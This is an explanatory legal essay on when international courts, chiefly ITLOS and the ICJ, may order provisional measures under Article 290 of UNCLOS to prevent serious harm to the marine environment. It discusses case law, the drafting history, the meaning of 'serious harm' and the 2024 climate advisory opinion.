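# Preventing serious harm to the marine environment as a ground for provisional measures

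## Court orders before judgment, and what Article 290 adds

Provisional measures are binding orders that a court makes before it decides a case, to stop harm that a final judgment could not undo. In disputes between states, they usually protect the rights the two sides are arguing about. Article 290 of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea (UNCLOS), the 1982 treaty that sets out what states may and may not do at sea, also allows a court to order them "to prevent serious harm to the marine environment". A state can therefore ask for an order on either ground or both.

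Suppose a state starts building a causeway across a shallow strait that it shares with a neighbour. The neighbour sues because it believes the causeway will close the channel to its port and bury the seagrass on both shores. Construction will take eighteen months, but the case will take three years, because each government has to file its arguments, answer the other's and then plead in person. Unless the court can stop the work before judgment, the causeway will be finished before the judges rule. Money might make up for the port's lost trade, but it would not bring back the channel or the seagrass.

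Thomas Mensah, a judge of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS), set out the reasoning for these orders in his 2002 article *Provisional Measures in the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea*. He wrote that a party deserves reasonable assurance that nobody will alter the thing in dispute so far that winning becomes useless. He was just as clear that an order can harm the other party. The state building the causeway, for example, may turn out to have been within its rights, and it will then have lost three years for nothing. Iceland made this complaint in 1973, in a case about its fishing limits before the International Court of Justice (ICJ), arguing that freezing the situation might itself do irreparable harm to the Icelandic nation. Because an early order can injure a party that has done nothing wrong, judges treat provisional measures as exceptional and attach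 conditions to them.

### The courts that can use Article 290

Article 287 of UNCLOS lets a state declare in advance which of four bodies it prefers for settling disputes, as Tomas Heidar, then President of ITLOS, explained in a lecture in Singapore, *Complementarity between Hamburg and The Hague* (2026). Two of the four are standing courts. The ICJ, in The Hague, is the principal judicial organ of the United Nations and hears disputes from every part of international law. ITLOS, in Hamburg, is the only permanent court that UNCLOS created. According to ITLOS' guide to its proceedings, the states parties elect its 21 judges for nine-year terms. ITLOS also has a Seabed Disputes Chamber for cases about mining the international seabed.

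The other two options are arbitration under Annex VII or Annex VIII to the treaty. Annex VIII arbitration, for technical matters such as fisheries and pollution, has never had a case. An Annex VII tribunal is a panel of arbitrators formed for a single dispute and dissolved afterwards. Cases go to Annex VII arbitration by default if the two states chose different bodies or if one of them never chose. The parties help to pick the arbitrators, and where they cannot agree, which Heidar said is often, the President of ITLOS makes the remaining appointments. Because this takes months, paragraph 5 of Article 290 provides for the period when there is no tribunal to ask for an order.

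### The conditions in paragraph 1

Paragraph 1 gives any of the four bodies a general power to order provisional measures, but only in a dispute that a party has "duly submitted" to it. Peter Tomka, then Vice-President of the ICJ, and the legal scholar Gleider Hernández pointed out that provisional measures always depend on a main case. A government that fears harm to the sea therefore cannot ask for an order without also bringing a claim that another state has broken UNCLOS, and it must normally have exchanged views with that state beforehand.

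The court must then consider that it has jurisdiction prima facie (at first sight), a provisional finding that the court deciding the merits would have power over the dispute. The judges need not finally satisfy themselves that they have jurisdiction, but they may act only if the treaty provisions the applicant relies on appear to offer a basis for it. ITLOS settled this wording in 1998, and its Seabed Disputes Chamber repeated it in July 2026 in *Case concerning an inquiry by the International Seabed Authority* (2026). Mensah called the level of proof relatively low and asked only whether jurisdiction was so "obviously excluded" that a hearing on the merits was extremely unlikely.

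A low threshold for jurisdiction can produce orders that are later revoked. In 1999 ITLOS restrained Japan, Australia and New Zealand in a dispute over southern bluefin tuna, after finding that an Annex VII tribunal would prima facie have jurisdiction. The arbitrators then heard fuller argument, decided in 2000 that they lacked jurisdiction, and revoked the measures. Mensah insisted that this did not overrule ITLOS, since the two bodies had answered different questions. That is legally correct, but it does little for a government that has already spent a year under restraint.

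Applicants can still fail the test. Around the end of 2010, Tomka and Hernández wrote in *Provisional Measures in the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea*, a chapter with the same title as Mensah's article, that ITLOS had never rejected a request because it manifestly lacked jurisdiction. They also thought jurisdiction might be a problem in disputes about the sea that depend on who owns the land. Argentina later brought such a dispute, asking ITLOS to suspend Sea Lion, an oil project north of the Falkland Islands, which Britain controls and Argentina claims as the Malvinas. The judges refused by 18 votes to 3 on 28 November 2026, Tobin and Miller (2026) reported in *Argentina's bid to stop UK oil activity near Falklands rejected*. According to MercoPress' *Law of the sea tribunal rejects Argentina's bid to halt Sea Lion* (2026), they refused because Argentina's claims would have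 required a ruling on sovereignty over the islands, which lies outside UNCLOS. A request that fails this test gets no order on either ground, however grave the danger to the sea.

If the court does have jurisdiction at first sight, it may order "any provisional measures which it considers appropriate under the circumstances", to last until the final decision. It may do so either to protect the rights that each side claims in the dispute or to prevent serious harm to the marine environment. The treaty joins these two purposes with "or", and the next section discusses how far the environmental ground can justify an order by itself.

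Bankes (2015) notes in *ITLOS, The Enrica Lexie Incident and the Prescription of Provisional Measures* that paragraph 1 of Article 290 does not contain the words "urgency" or "irreparable", but that courts still require urgency and often irreparable harm as well. ITLOS now defines urgency as a real and imminent risk of irreparable prejudice to a party's rights before the final decision. Irreparable prejudice is damage that a later judgment or payment could not remedy.

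The Seabed Disputes Chamber applied this formula in its case of July 2026. Nauru Ocean Resources Inc. (NORI) has a contract with the International Seabed Authority, the body that manages the seabed beyond national waters, to explore for minerals on the deep seabed. The Authority was inquiring into whether NORI might be in breach of its obligations, and NORI complained that nobody had told it the basis of the inquiry or the procedure. The Chamber found NORI's claimed right to a fair procedure plausible, without deciding whether NORI had that right or whether the Authority had infringed it, and found a link between the right and the measures NORI wanted. The Authority argued that money could repair any harm because NORI stood to lose only revenue. The Chamber disagreed, because a party that misses its chance to be heard while a decision is being made cannot ordinarily get that chance back.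 It also found the Authority's assurances of fair treatment too general to remove the risk.

ITLOS wrote this formula for the parties' rights. In the July order, the judges named both grounds, preserving those rights and preventing serious harm to the marine environment, but then explained urgency only as a risk to the rights. NORI's case did not require them to say more. In 2002, Mensah had assumed that harm to the marine environment must also be irreversible before a court intervenes, but he was extending the test for rights by analogy.

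### Requests, changes and compliance

Under paragraph 2 a court may change or withdraw its measures as soon as the circumstances that justified them have changed or ceased to exist. If the builders of the causeway went bankrupt and left, for example, the court could withdraw its order to stop work. Under paragraph 3 a court may prescribe, modify or revoke measures only if a party to the dispute asks, however alarming the evidence, and only after the parties have had an opportunity to be heard. Under paragraph 4 the court gives notice of the outcome to the parties and to any other states parties it thinks should know.

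Article 290(6) obliges the parties to comply promptly with provisional measures, and nobody has seriously doubted that these measures bind the states they address. The British government accepted that any measures ITLOS ordered would be binding on the day Argentina filed its request about Sea Lion, according to MercoPress' *London says it will abide by any law of the sea* (2026).

### Paragraph 5: an order before the arbitrators sit

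Suppose the dispute over the causeway is going to Annex VII arbitration. The neighbour has sent its notice of claim and cement is already going into the water, but there are no arbitrators yet. Under paragraph 5, the two states may agree on any court to deal with provisional measures in the meantime. If they have not agreed within two weeks of the request for measures, either may go to ITLOS.

This power is unusual because, as Mensah observed, ITLOS is restraining states that may never have accepted its jurisdiction over their dispute, in a case whose merits another body will decide. The judges therefore ask whether the future arbitral tribunal, rather than ITLOS itself, would have jurisdiction. Once that tribunal is formed, it may modify, revoke or affirm what ITLOS has ordered.

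The procedure moves fast. In ITLOS's *Case concerning hydrocarbon exploitation in the South-West Atlantic Ocean* (2026), the Sea Lion case, Argentina sent Britain its notice of arbitration, which included a request for measures, on 28 September 2026. The request went to ITLOS on 13 October, one day after the two weeks ran out. ITLOS's *Press Releases 2026* (2026) date the hearing to 10 and 11 November. The order followed on 28 November, 46 days after the request reached ITLOS, compared with 43 days for NORI's request under paragraph 1.

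Paragraph 5 does contain the word "urgency", but with a narrower meaning. Under paragraph 1 the judges consider the whole period before the final decision, which may be years off, while under paragraph 5 they consider only the period before the arbitrators can take over. If the state building the causeway promises to pour no concrete for six months, and the arbitrators will sit in four months, ITLOS has no reason to act, even though the strait would certainly be gone before a final award. The same facts could justify an order under paragraph 1.

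The end of the shorter period has shifted slightly. Mensah put it at the constitution of the arbitral tribunal. By 2015 ITLOS was considering the risk up to the time when that tribunal is "in a position to modify, revoke or affirm" the measures, which could be somewhat later, since new arbitrators need time to organise themselves and hear the parties.

The text of paragraph 5 sets a demanding test, but judges may not apply it strictly. The 2015 case concerned two Italian marines whom the Indian authorities had arrested on suspicion of murdering two fishermen off Kerala. India's Supreme Court had already halted the criminal proceedings, and India's counsel thought they were unlikely to resume before the arbitrators sat. ITLOS nevertheless ordered both countries, by 15 votes to 6, to suspend all court proceedings. Bankes found that the majority said remarkably little about urgency, and most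 of the dissenting judges objected on the same point. The case suggests that a majority that wants to keep the peace between two governments can find the test met without much proof.

### What a request must contain, and what the judges may order

Article 290 leaves the details to each court. ITLOS (2021) sets them out in Articles 89 to 95 of its Rules. A request must be in writing and specify the measures the party wants, the reasons for them, and the possible consequences of a refusal for the parties' rights or for the prevention of serious harm to the marine environment. A request under paragraph 5 must also explain why the arbitral tribunal would have jurisdiction and why the matter is urgent.

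Requests for provisional measures take priority over all other business except applications to free detained ships and crews, and the hearing must be held at the earliest possible date. Until the judges meet, the President may call on the parties to do nothing that would prevent a later order from having its effect. The President did so in NORI's case on 29 June 2026, at NORI's request, and the call nearly worked against NORI. The Authority read the wording so broadly that it advised its technical commission to stop considering the extension of NORI's contract, which was due to expire on 22 July. The commission later decided to go ahead with the extension.

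Article 89, paragraph 5, has the largest practical effect. It allows the judges to prescribe measures "different in whole or in part from those requested" and to decide which party must carry out each one. NORI asked the ITLOS chamber to halt the inquiry. The chamber let it continue but ordered the Authority to follow due process and give NORI the information it needed to answer. In the case of the marines, Italy sought restraint on India alone, but the order bound both states. Mensah found that the measures differed in some way from the request in each of the first three cases.

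Under the usual reading of Article 290, which Tomka and Hernández took from the Italian judge Tullio Treves, paragraph 3 limits who can start the process. Once a party has started it, paragraph 1 lets the judges order whatever they consider appropriate. ITLOS has followed this reading since its earliest cases. It is not obvious that a court that may act only when a party asks may order measures nobody requested, and Ivan Shearer, who sat as a judge in the tuna case, suggested that the rule allowing this might exceed what UNCLOS permits. But the usual reading fits the words of the treaty better.

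If the judges refuse a request, a party may make a new one in the same case if it has new facts. When the judges do order measures, each party must report as soon as possible on what it has done to comply. It is less clear what the judges can do about a bad report, because they may change their measures only when a party asks.

### How the ICJ's own power differs

The ICJ has ordered provisional measures for far longer than ITLOS, and the drafters of UNCLOS borrowed heavily from the ICJ's practice. Article 41 of the ICJ Statute allows the court to "indicate" measures that ought to be taken to preserve "the respective rights of either party". The article does not mention the environment or any other interest beyond those of the two states in court. A government that wants the ICJ to protect a river or a forest under Article 41 therefore has to present the damage as an injury to one of its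 own rights.

Unlike ITLOS under Article 290, the ICJ can order provisional measures without a request and, in exceptional cases, before hearing both sides. In 1999, when Germany asked it to stop the execution of a German citizen in the United States, the ICJ ordered measures without waiting to hear the American side. The verb "indicate" caused decades of argument about whether states had to obey the ICJ's measures. The ICJ settled the question in 2001, when it held in its judgment in the same dispute, *LaGrand*, that its measures are binding. The ICJ may ask the parties for information about their compliance but need not. According to *The ICJ's New Rules on Provisional Measures Reports* (Open Legal Blog Archive, 2026), it amended the relevant rule in December 2025 to open compliance reports to the public, with effect from 2 February 2026.

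The grounds for provisional measures depend on the treaty that governs the dispute, not on which court hears it. When two states bring an UNCLOS dispute to the ICJ under Article 287, the ICJ applies Article 290 and so, as Mensah stressed, may also order measures to prevent serious harm to the marine environment.

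## The marine environment as something protected apart from the parties' rights

Article 290 allows provisional measures to preserve the parties' rights "or" to prevent serious harm to the marine environment. If the environmental ground is independent, a state can ask a court to stop pollution that will never affect its own waters, fish or ships. If it is not, the state must still be defending a right of its own, and the environmental ground only makes an order easier to obtain or widens what the order can cover. The question matters because more than half of the ocean lies beyond any state's national waters.

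### Fallout on the applicants' territory

A few years before the drafters settled these words, the ICJ showed how far a court can go with the rights ground alone. In 1973 France was testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere over Mururoa, an atoll in French Polynesia, and Australia and New Zealand asked the ICJ to stop the tests until it had decided their cases. Australia claimed that it shared with every other state a right to be free from atmospheric tests by anyone. It also claimed that fallout landing on its soil without its consent violated its sovereignty, and that the tests infringed the freedom of the high seas by polluting the water and keeping ships and aircraft away.

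The ICJ granted both requests on 22 June 1973, by eight votes to six, but only to keep fallout off the applicants' territory. The judges thought the evidence did not rule out irreparable damage to Australia from fallout on its land, and they saw no need for measures to protect the other rights it had claimed. They told France to avoid tests that deposited fallout on Australian territory or, in the parallel order, on New Zealand, the Cook Islands, Niue or the Tokelau Islands. This wording did not cover tests whose fallout landed only at sea. France refused to take part in the case and tested again that summer.

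*Separate Opinion of Judge Laing*, written when ITLOS made its first order on provisional measures in 1998, is long because Laing thought Article 290 so new. The case, *M/V Saiga (No. 2)*, concerned a tanker that Guinea had arrested, not pollution, so his remarks on the environment did not affect the result. He found that before UNCLOS hardly anyone had treated environmental protection as a reason for provisional measures in itself. The notable exception was the scholar Jerome Elkind, who in 1981 seemed to include environmental harm among the situations that a complaining party could not reasonably be expected to endure, though even his test depends on how the harm affects that party.

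### The negotiations of 1975 and 1976

The conference that wrote UNCLOS first met at the end of 1973, six months after the ICJ's orders. In July 1975 its President circulated a first draft of the articles on disputes, the United Nations' *Informal single negotiating text (part IV)* (1975). The draft drew heavily on the work of an informal group and did not bind any government. Delegates debated a revised version in August 1976 at an informal meeting, where an unnamed observer took notes, partly in German, titled *Dispute Settlement. First Informal Plenary Meeting* (1976).

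By then the draft article on provisional measures already mentioned danger to the marine environment. France wanted to cut the last three lines of the article's first paragraph, including this ground, as unnecessary. That would apparently have left judges with a power to order measures for no stated purpose. Brazil wanted to keep the ground but narrow it to "important, irreparable harm", and Fiji also wanted stricter wording. Algeria wanted a broader power that would let a court order measures whenever something endangered the common heritage of mankind, the conference's name for the seabed beyond national waters and the minerals there. The note-taker added in brackets that the court could do so regardless of the interests of the parties to the dispute.

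Delegates also disagreed about whether a court should be able to act without a request. Switzerland pointed out that the ICJ could. The note-taker listed the United States, the Soviet Union, Brazil, Ecuador, Chile, Cameroon and Iran on Switzerland's side, and only Liberia and Yugoslavia against.

In November 1976 the President issued the United Nations' *Revised single negotiating text (part IV)* (1976). It allowed courts to order provisional measures to preserve the parties' rights "or to prevent serious harm to the marine environment", and the quoted words went into the 1982 treaty unchanged. The text did not include the word "irreparable", which Brazil had wanted, or the common heritage, which Algeria had wanted. A court could still act only if a party asked, although most speakers on that point had wanted courts to be able to act without a request. The President explained in an introductory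 note that he had followed the debate where it showed a clear trend, and had otherwise kept the thrust of the existing draft where it appeared to be a compromise. He did not justify the individual choices in the article.

No speaker in the notes explained why the marine environment deserved a ground of its own. Laing later wrote that the drafters were acknowledging the vital importance of Part XII of UNCLOS, which covers the protection of the marine environment. He may well be right, but he was inferring their motives more than twenty years afterwards.

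The drafting record is therefore weak evidence on whether the ground is independent of the parties' rights. An opponent of independence could argue that the conference heard and rejected Algeria's proposal for measures regardless of the parties' interests. But Algeria was asking courts to protect the common heritage as well, and the remark about the parties' interests is an observer's explanatory comment in brackets. In any case, the rules of treaty interpretation give a treaty's text priority over its drafting record.

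### Arguments for an independent ground

Mensah stated most clearly that serious harm to the marine environment is a ground for provisional measures independent of the parties' rights. He wrote that a party may ask ITLOS for measures "mainly or even solely" to prevent such harm, and that the judges may order them even without evidence of danger to any specific right of that party. *Protecting and Preserving the Marine Environment in Disputed Areas*, a paper on seismic surveys in contested waters, takes the same view. Laing put preventing this harm on the same level as preserving the parties' rights, and ranked everything else that courts discuss, including irreparable harm, below them.

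The simplest argument for this reading is the word "or". A court that may act to preserve the parties' rights or to prevent serious harm may act for either purpose. Also, if every order to protect the sea had to protect a party's right as well, a court could make all such orders on the rights ground, and the drafters would have had no reason to add a second one.

The rest of the treaty supports this reading. Part XII, *Protection and Preservation of the Marine Environment*, opens with Article 192, under which states "have the obligation to protect and preserve the marine environment". The obligation has no geographical limit and does not depend on damage to anybody. Article 194 deals separately with pollution that damages other states and their environment, so the drafters evidently distinguished harm to other states from harm to the sea itself. If courts could make interim orders only for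 injured states, the general duty would lack protection in waters that no coastal state looks after.

Laing noticed that the two grounds also differ in whether an order freezes the situation until judgment. Orders that preserve rights generally do, while he thought that orders to prevent environmental harm would do so "usually, but possibly not always". Suppose a port has been releasing cyanide into a bay for ten years. Freezing the situation would let the release continue, so a court that wants to prevent the harm has to order the port to change what it is doing.

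### Arguments for tying the ground to rights

The opposite reading seems to have few open defenders. Treves (1999), in *Separate Opinion of Judge Treves*, came closest to it in the bluefin tuna case, where Australia and New Zealand claimed rights in the conservation of the tuna. He began from the view that provisional measures are by nature meant to preserve the parties' rights, and used the environmental ground to decide how grave the danger to those rights had to be. The ICJ would have looked for irreparable prejudice, but Treves thought it enough that the tuna stock faced serious harm, because the rights concerned the conservation of the stock itself. He remarked that the order was not entirely clear on this point.

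Treves' approach answers the argument that the environmental ground would be redundant if a court could use it only in a dispute about rights. The words would still have an effect, since they replace "irreparable" with "serious" as the measure of harm. They could also let a court that is already protecting a right add measures for the surrounding sea. Treves did not say, however, that a court needs a threatened right before it can use the ground. The question did not arise in the tuna case, because both applicants were claiming rights.

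The better arguments for this reading come from the structure of Article 290. Measures last "pending the final decision", which settles a dispute between two parties. If the applicant has no right at stake, it is not obvious what the order would preserve until the judgment. A court also cannot act unless a party asks, which is odd if the power is supposed to serve everyone. And Laing himself wrote that provisional measures "are not, in any way, a form of *actio popularis*", a lawsuit that anyone may bring on the public's behalf.

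None of these arguments is decisive. Two states can disagree about whether one of them is breaking Article 192 even if the breach has not hurt the other, and a judgment can settle that disagreement. An interim order then protects the sea so that the judgment will still be of some use. The rule about requests is usually read as limiting only who may start the process. Laing's remark about the *actio popularis* comes from a footnote to a passage on third states whose ships Guinea had also allegedly stopped. He meant that those states could not benefit from the order, and he was not discussing the environment.

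The independent reading therefore fits the treaty better, but it only frees the applicant from having to show danger to its own rights when it asks for an order. The applicant still needs a main case that the court can hear, and whether a state that has suffered no injury can bring one depends on whether the other state owes the duty to it. ITLOS has not yet had to choose between the readings, because the states that have asked it to protect the sea have always claimed rights of their own as well.

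### What has to be plausible

A court can order provisional measures before it knows whether the rights they protect exist, so it needs a way to reject hopeless claims. In 1933 Dionisio Anzilotti, a judge of the ICJ's predecessor, argued that a state requesting such measures should have to show that its rights might exist, and Mohamed Shahabuddeen revived the idea at the ICJ in 1991. The ICJ adopted a version of it in 2009, in a case between Belgium and Senegal, when it held that it should order provisional measures only if the rights a party asserts are "at least plausible". It also requires a link between those rights and the measures. ITLOS has since adopted the test, which is why the Seabed Disputes Chamber asked in July 2026 whether NORI's claimed right to a fair procedure was plausible.

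The ICJ's order of 8 March 2011 in *Costa Rica v. Nicaragua* shows how the test works when the natural environment is at risk. Both states claimed a small area of wetland at the mouth of the San Juan River, where Nicaragua had sent people and was cutting a channel. Costa Rica had listed the wetland for protection under the Ramsar Convention, a treaty on wetlands of international importance, and complained that Nicaragua was felling trees and damaging the soil.

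The ICJ first found that Costa Rica's claim to sovereignty over the area was plausible. It then ordered both states to keep their personnel out, except that Costa Rica could send civilian staff to protect the environment, but only as needed to avoid irreparable prejudice to that part of the wetland. Costa Rica had to consult the Ramsar Convention's secretariat and give Nicaragua notice first. The court refused to halt Nicaragua's dredging of the river itself because the evidence did not show a risk of irreparable prejudice to Costa Rica.

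This order benefited the wetland, and by involving the Ramsar secretariat the judges gave some weight to other states' interest in it. But the protection depended on who might own the land. If both governments had agreed that the area was Nicaraguan, Nicaragua could have cut the trees, and Costa Rica could have complained only about damage that spread across the border.

The plausibility test cannot be applied literally to an applicant that relies only on the environmental ground. Such an applicant claims that the sea is in danger and does not ask the court to protect any right of its own, so there is no right whose plausibility the judges could examine. They could drop the test, but that would be hard on the respondent, because prima facie jurisdiction is easy to establish and has little to do with the strength of the claim. A state might then have to shut down a port for three years because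 of an accusation with no basis in law.

A better solution is to apply the test to the respondent's duty instead of the applicant's right. The judges would ask whether it is plausible that UNCLOS obliges the respondent to prevent this kind of harm and that the respondent is failing to do so. This would be a small change. In 1998, before the ICJ had settled on the word "plausible", Laing thought a party needed only a claim with "juridical substance or significance". A claim that another state is breaching Article 192 can meet that standard even if the breach has not injured the claimant.

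The requirement of a link needs a similar adjustment. The harm that the court prevents should be harm that the alleged breach is causing or is about to cause. This ties the environmental ground to the dispute without tying it to the applicant's own interests. In the example of the causeway across the shared strait, the neighbour might also ask the court to close a sewage outfall two hundred kilometres away, which its claim does not mention. The outfall may be doing serious harm to the marine environment, and on a very literal reading of "or" the court could close it. But the final decision will not deal with the outfall, so the order would not be pending a decision about it. To that extent, the argument from the words "pending the final decision" is sound.

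### Waste in the middle of the ocean

Suppose a state licenses a company to dump chemical waste in the South Pacific, more than two thousand kilometres from the nearest island. The currents there circle slowly and hold the waste in place. Nobody fishes in the area and no shipping route crosses it. Within two years the waste will kill most of the animal life in a stretch of sea the size of Portugal. A state on the other side of the world sues under Articles 192 and 194 and asks for an order to stop the dumping until judgment.

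If the ICJ applied Article 41 of its Statute as it did in 1973, it would probably refuse to order provisional measures, because the waste does not reach any state's territory. The applicant would have to argue that being a party to the treaty gives it a right to other parties' compliance. The ICJ has allowed uninjured states to sue on this basis in later cases about torture and genocide, so the argument is stronger than it was in 1973. But such a right is an awkward basis for provisional measures, because a trivial breach infringes it as much as a disastrous one, and judges therefore cannot use it to decide how much damage would justify an order.

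If Article 290 applies but the environmental ground depends on the parties' rights, the applicant must make the same argument. If the judges accept it, they can at least assess the danger by asking whether the harm to the sea is serious, but otherwise they have to refuse the order, even if they are certain that the animals will die.

If the ground is independent, the applicant can get its order by showing only that the court appears at first sight to have jurisdiction, that the dumping plausibly breaks UNCLOS, and that serious harm will occur before the case is over. If the judges later decide that a state with no injury cannot bring the claim, the case and the order would end, but the company would have had to keep its waste out of the water until then.

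If three fishing boats from the applicant state were also working at the edge of the area, the ICJ could protect their catch under Article 41, but the licensing state might comply by moving the dumping site further from the boats, much as France could have waited for the right wind. If the environmental ground widens the remedies in a dispute about rights, the boats would give the court a right to protect, and it could then add measures for the whole area. Protection for an area of ocean the size of Portugal would thus depend on whether three boats happened to be fishing beside it. The drafters are unlikely to have wanted this result, which the independent reading avoids.

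## What counts as serious harm to the marine environment

UNCLOS does not define "serious harm", so a court has to work out the meaning from other parts of the treaty and from the rules that states have made under it. Waste that kills most of the animals in an area of sea the size of Portugal obviously does serious harm, but most requests for provisional measures will concern less clear cases.

### The marine environment and pollution

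UNCLOS does not define "marine environment" either, although Part XII uses the term throughout. ITLOS interpreted it in an advisory opinion on climate change of 21 May 2024, which answered questions of law without deciding a dispute between states. *Advisory Opinion on the Request for an Advisory Opinion* (Khng, 2024) introduces the full text. The judges took the term to cover both a space and its contents. The space includes estuaries and coastlines, which some articles of the treaty name. The contents include fish and other marine life, as ITLOS had found in the bluefin tuna case of 1999. The judges also took account of a definition in the International Seabed Authority's regulations, which covers the physical, chemical, geological and biological conditions that determine the state of the marine ecosystem, along with the water, the seabed and the air above.

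Under Article 194(5), states must protect rare or fragile ecosystems and the habitats of depleted, threatened or endangered species. ITLOS thought these ecosystems had to be identified case by case. For the species, it pointed to the lists in CITES, the treaty on trade in endangered species. Article 194(5) sets no threshold for serious harm, but it gives a court a reason to consider what an activity damages as well as how much damage it does. Trawling ten hectares of ordinary sand may do little lasting damage, but an area that size could be the entire range of a rare coral.

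Under Article 1, pollution of the marine environment has three elements: a substance or energy, its direct or indirect introduction into the marine environment by humans, and actual or likely harmful effects. The article's examples include harm to marine life, hazards to human health and hindrance to fishing. ITLOS noted that the definition does not specify how likely or how severe the effects must be.

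Pollution and serious harm to the marine environment therefore overlap only in part, so a state that asks for an order on the environmental ground does not have to prove pollution. A sewage leak that makes a beach unsafe for swimmers for a week is pollution, even if no marine animal suffers. Divers who strip a reef of its giant clams can ruin it without putting anything into the water. Article 192 covers that damage too, since ITLOS read the duty to protect and preserve the marine environment as extending to any type of harm or threat.

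### The Seabed Authority's definition

The only official definition of "serious harm to the marine environment" comes from the law on seabed mining. It appears in the International Seabed Authority's (2013) amended regulations on exploring for polymetallic nodules, lumps of metal ore on the deep ocean floor. The regulations define serious harm as any effect of activities on the international seabed that represents "a significant adverse change in the marine environment". The Authority's rules determine when a change reaches that level, and those rules must draw on internationally recognised standards and practices.

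Several rules depend on this definition. Nobody may prospect for nodules where "substantial evidence indicates the risk of serious harm", and a prospector must immediately report any incident that threatens such harm. Slides on the International Seabed Authority's website (2022) also list emergency orders, financial guarantees and monitoring among the subjects where the concept appears. UNCLOS itself allows the Authority's council to suspend mining operations to prevent serious harm to the marine environment.

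The definition replaces one vague term with another, and scientists have been trying to make it measurable. *Defining "serious harm" to the marine environment* treats serious harm as a level of damage that calls for strong action to avoid it, and looks for thresholds and indicators of significant adverse change. CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, used data from test mining by TMC, the company that owns NORI. According to Marine Technology News' *Seabed Mining*, CSIRO proposed a traffic-light scheme with green for minor impacts, orange for moderate ones and red for major, irreversible damage. The regulations do not mention irreversibility, so a regulator that acted only at red might act too late. The Authority had still not adopted its rules for commercial mining in October 2026, as Mathlouthi (2026) noted in *The plume carries no flag*, although the United States had begun to license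 such mining outside the Authority.

A court applying Article 290 has good reason to consult the Authority's definition of serious harm. Article 290 and the Authority's regulations use the same phrase, the regulations implement the same treaty, and in 2024 ITLOS accepted the regulations' definition of "marine environment" as evidence of how states understand UNCLOS. But the regulations define serious harm only for their own purposes, and they cover only harm from mining.

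Article 206 is a further reason for caution. It requires states to assess a planned activity in advance, as far as practicable, if they have reasonable grounds to believe that it may cause "substantial pollution of or significant and harmful changes to the marine environment". If "serious" in Article 290 meant no more than "significant", almost any project that needed an assessment would also be a candidate for suspension. The threshold for an order to stop work should be higher, because an assessment takes some money and a few months of study, while an order can delay a project for several years even if the state was entitled to build it. The Authority's definition is more useful for identifying the kind of harm that counts, which is damage to the sea itself whether or not people suffer, than for deciding how much harm is required.

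### Significant, irreversible and irreparable harm

Suppose a port dredges a channel, and the silt smothers a few hectares of common seagrass that grows back within two years. The change may be significant enough to study before dredging begins, but it is hardly serious enough for an international court to stop the work.

A wrecked tanker, by contrast, may kill most of the seabirds and shellfish along 300 kilometres of coast. If the populations recover in fifteen years, the harm is reversible, but few people would deny that it is serious. If harm had to be irreversible, as Mensah assumed, provisional measures could not protect that coast. His assumption also fits badly with the drafters' choice to leave "irreparable" out of Article 290. In the climate opinion, ITLOS warned of "serious and irreversible harm", which also suggests that the two words mean different things, though judges sometimes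 pair adjectives for emphasis.

Reversibility affects how serious the harm is, because a reef that needs two centuries to recover has lost more than one that needs five years. A respondent may promise to repair the damage, and ITLOS has held that the duty to preserve the marine environment may include restoring habitats. But restoration can fail, and replanted seagrass often dies. A court should therefore give the promise only as much weight as the evidence for the restoration method supports.

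Harm can also be irreversible without being serious. Nodules grow by a few millimetres in a million years, so collecting one permanently removes a hard surface that sponges and other animals live on. The Authority's regulations nevertheless let a prospector take as many nodules as it needs for testing. Removing a few sacks of nodules from a plain that covers thousands of square kilometres makes no noticeable difference to the ecosystem.

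A party can suffer irreparable prejudice without any damage to nature, as NORI would have if it had lost its chance to be heard. By contrast, the waste in the empty South Pacific kills animals, but the state that brings the case loses nothing of its own.

### The climate opinion of 2024

Climate change is probably the greatest threat to the sea as a whole, and no single state causes it. In December 2022 a commission of small island states asked ITLOS what UNCLOS requires its parties to do about warming, rising seas and acidification. The judges answered unanimously, in what Khng describes as the first advisory opinion by an international judicial body on climate obligations.

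ITLOS began with the three elements of pollution. Greenhouse gases are substances, and the ocean absorbs carbon dioxide directly. The gases also trap heat, a form of energy, and the ocean stores most of it. The judges cited a finding by the UN's Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) that ocean warming accounted for 91% of the heating in the climate system. Warming and acidification damage marine life, so greenhouse gas emissions from human activity meet the definition of marine pollution.

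States must therefore take all necessary measures under Article 194 to prevent, reduce and control these emissions. ITLOS called this an obligation of due diligence. A state must make its best efforts, which means passing suitable laws, enforcing them and supervising private companies, but it does not have to guarantee clean seas. The effort required depends partly on the risk, which the judges measured by the probability and severity of harm. Because both are high for emissions, they called the standard "stringent". Richer states must do more than poorer ones. Compliance with the Paris Agreement, the 2015 climate treaty, does not automatically satisfy UNCLOS. However, ITLOS held that Article 194 does not require states to stop emitting at once.

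ITLOS's climate opinion makes it easier for a state seeking provisional measures to show that another state's failure to control its emissions plausibly breaches UNCLOS. Some governments had argued before the opinion that UNCLOS added nothing to the climate treaties. The opinion is not binding, but Qiu, Wu and Tai (2025), in *Judicialization and legal implications of international maritime governance*, expect it to influence states and other courts. The ICJ gave its own climate opinion in July 2025. ITLOS addressed what states must do, but not the consequences if they fail.

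### One state's emissions

The total harm from emissions is serious by any definition, but it is unclear whether a court could use Article 290 to order a single state to cut its emissions until judgment. ITLOS acknowledged that it would be difficult to show how one state's emissions damage another state, but treated this as a problem of proving causation that does not release any state from the duty. It also found that environmental assessments may cover cumulative impacts, since a project that looks insignificant alone may have significant effects when combined with others.

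It makes sense to count cumulative impacts in an assessment, which aims to establish what is happening to the sea, but an interim order has to change what happens. Article 194 of UNCLOS obliges states to "prevent, reduce and control" pollution, whereas Article 290 allows measures "to prevent serious harm". An order that slightly reduces a serious harm therefore does not prevent serious harm unless the part it prevents is itself serious.

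Most states could prevent very little warming by cutting their emissions while a case is pending. A state with 1% of the world's carbon dioxide emissions releases about 400 million tonnes a year, or 1.2 billion tonnes during a three-year case. The IPCC estimated in 2021 that every 1,000 billion tonnes warms the planet by about 0.45°C. If the state stopped emitting until judgment, it would avoid roughly 0.0005°C of warming. A state with 30% of emissions would avoid about 0.016°C. Both figures assume a complete stop, which a court could hardly order when the underlying duty does not require one.

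An order under Article 290 has to be justified by what would happen to the sea before the final judgment, and a breach alone is not enough. Slow harm caused by many emitters is therefore a poor fit for such orders, even when it is the gravest harm of all. Every emitter could escape an order by pointing to the others, and that would be a powerful objection to the same reasoning in a final judgment. But there a court can find that a state broke its duty without measuring the damage, because due diligence concerns the state's conduct.

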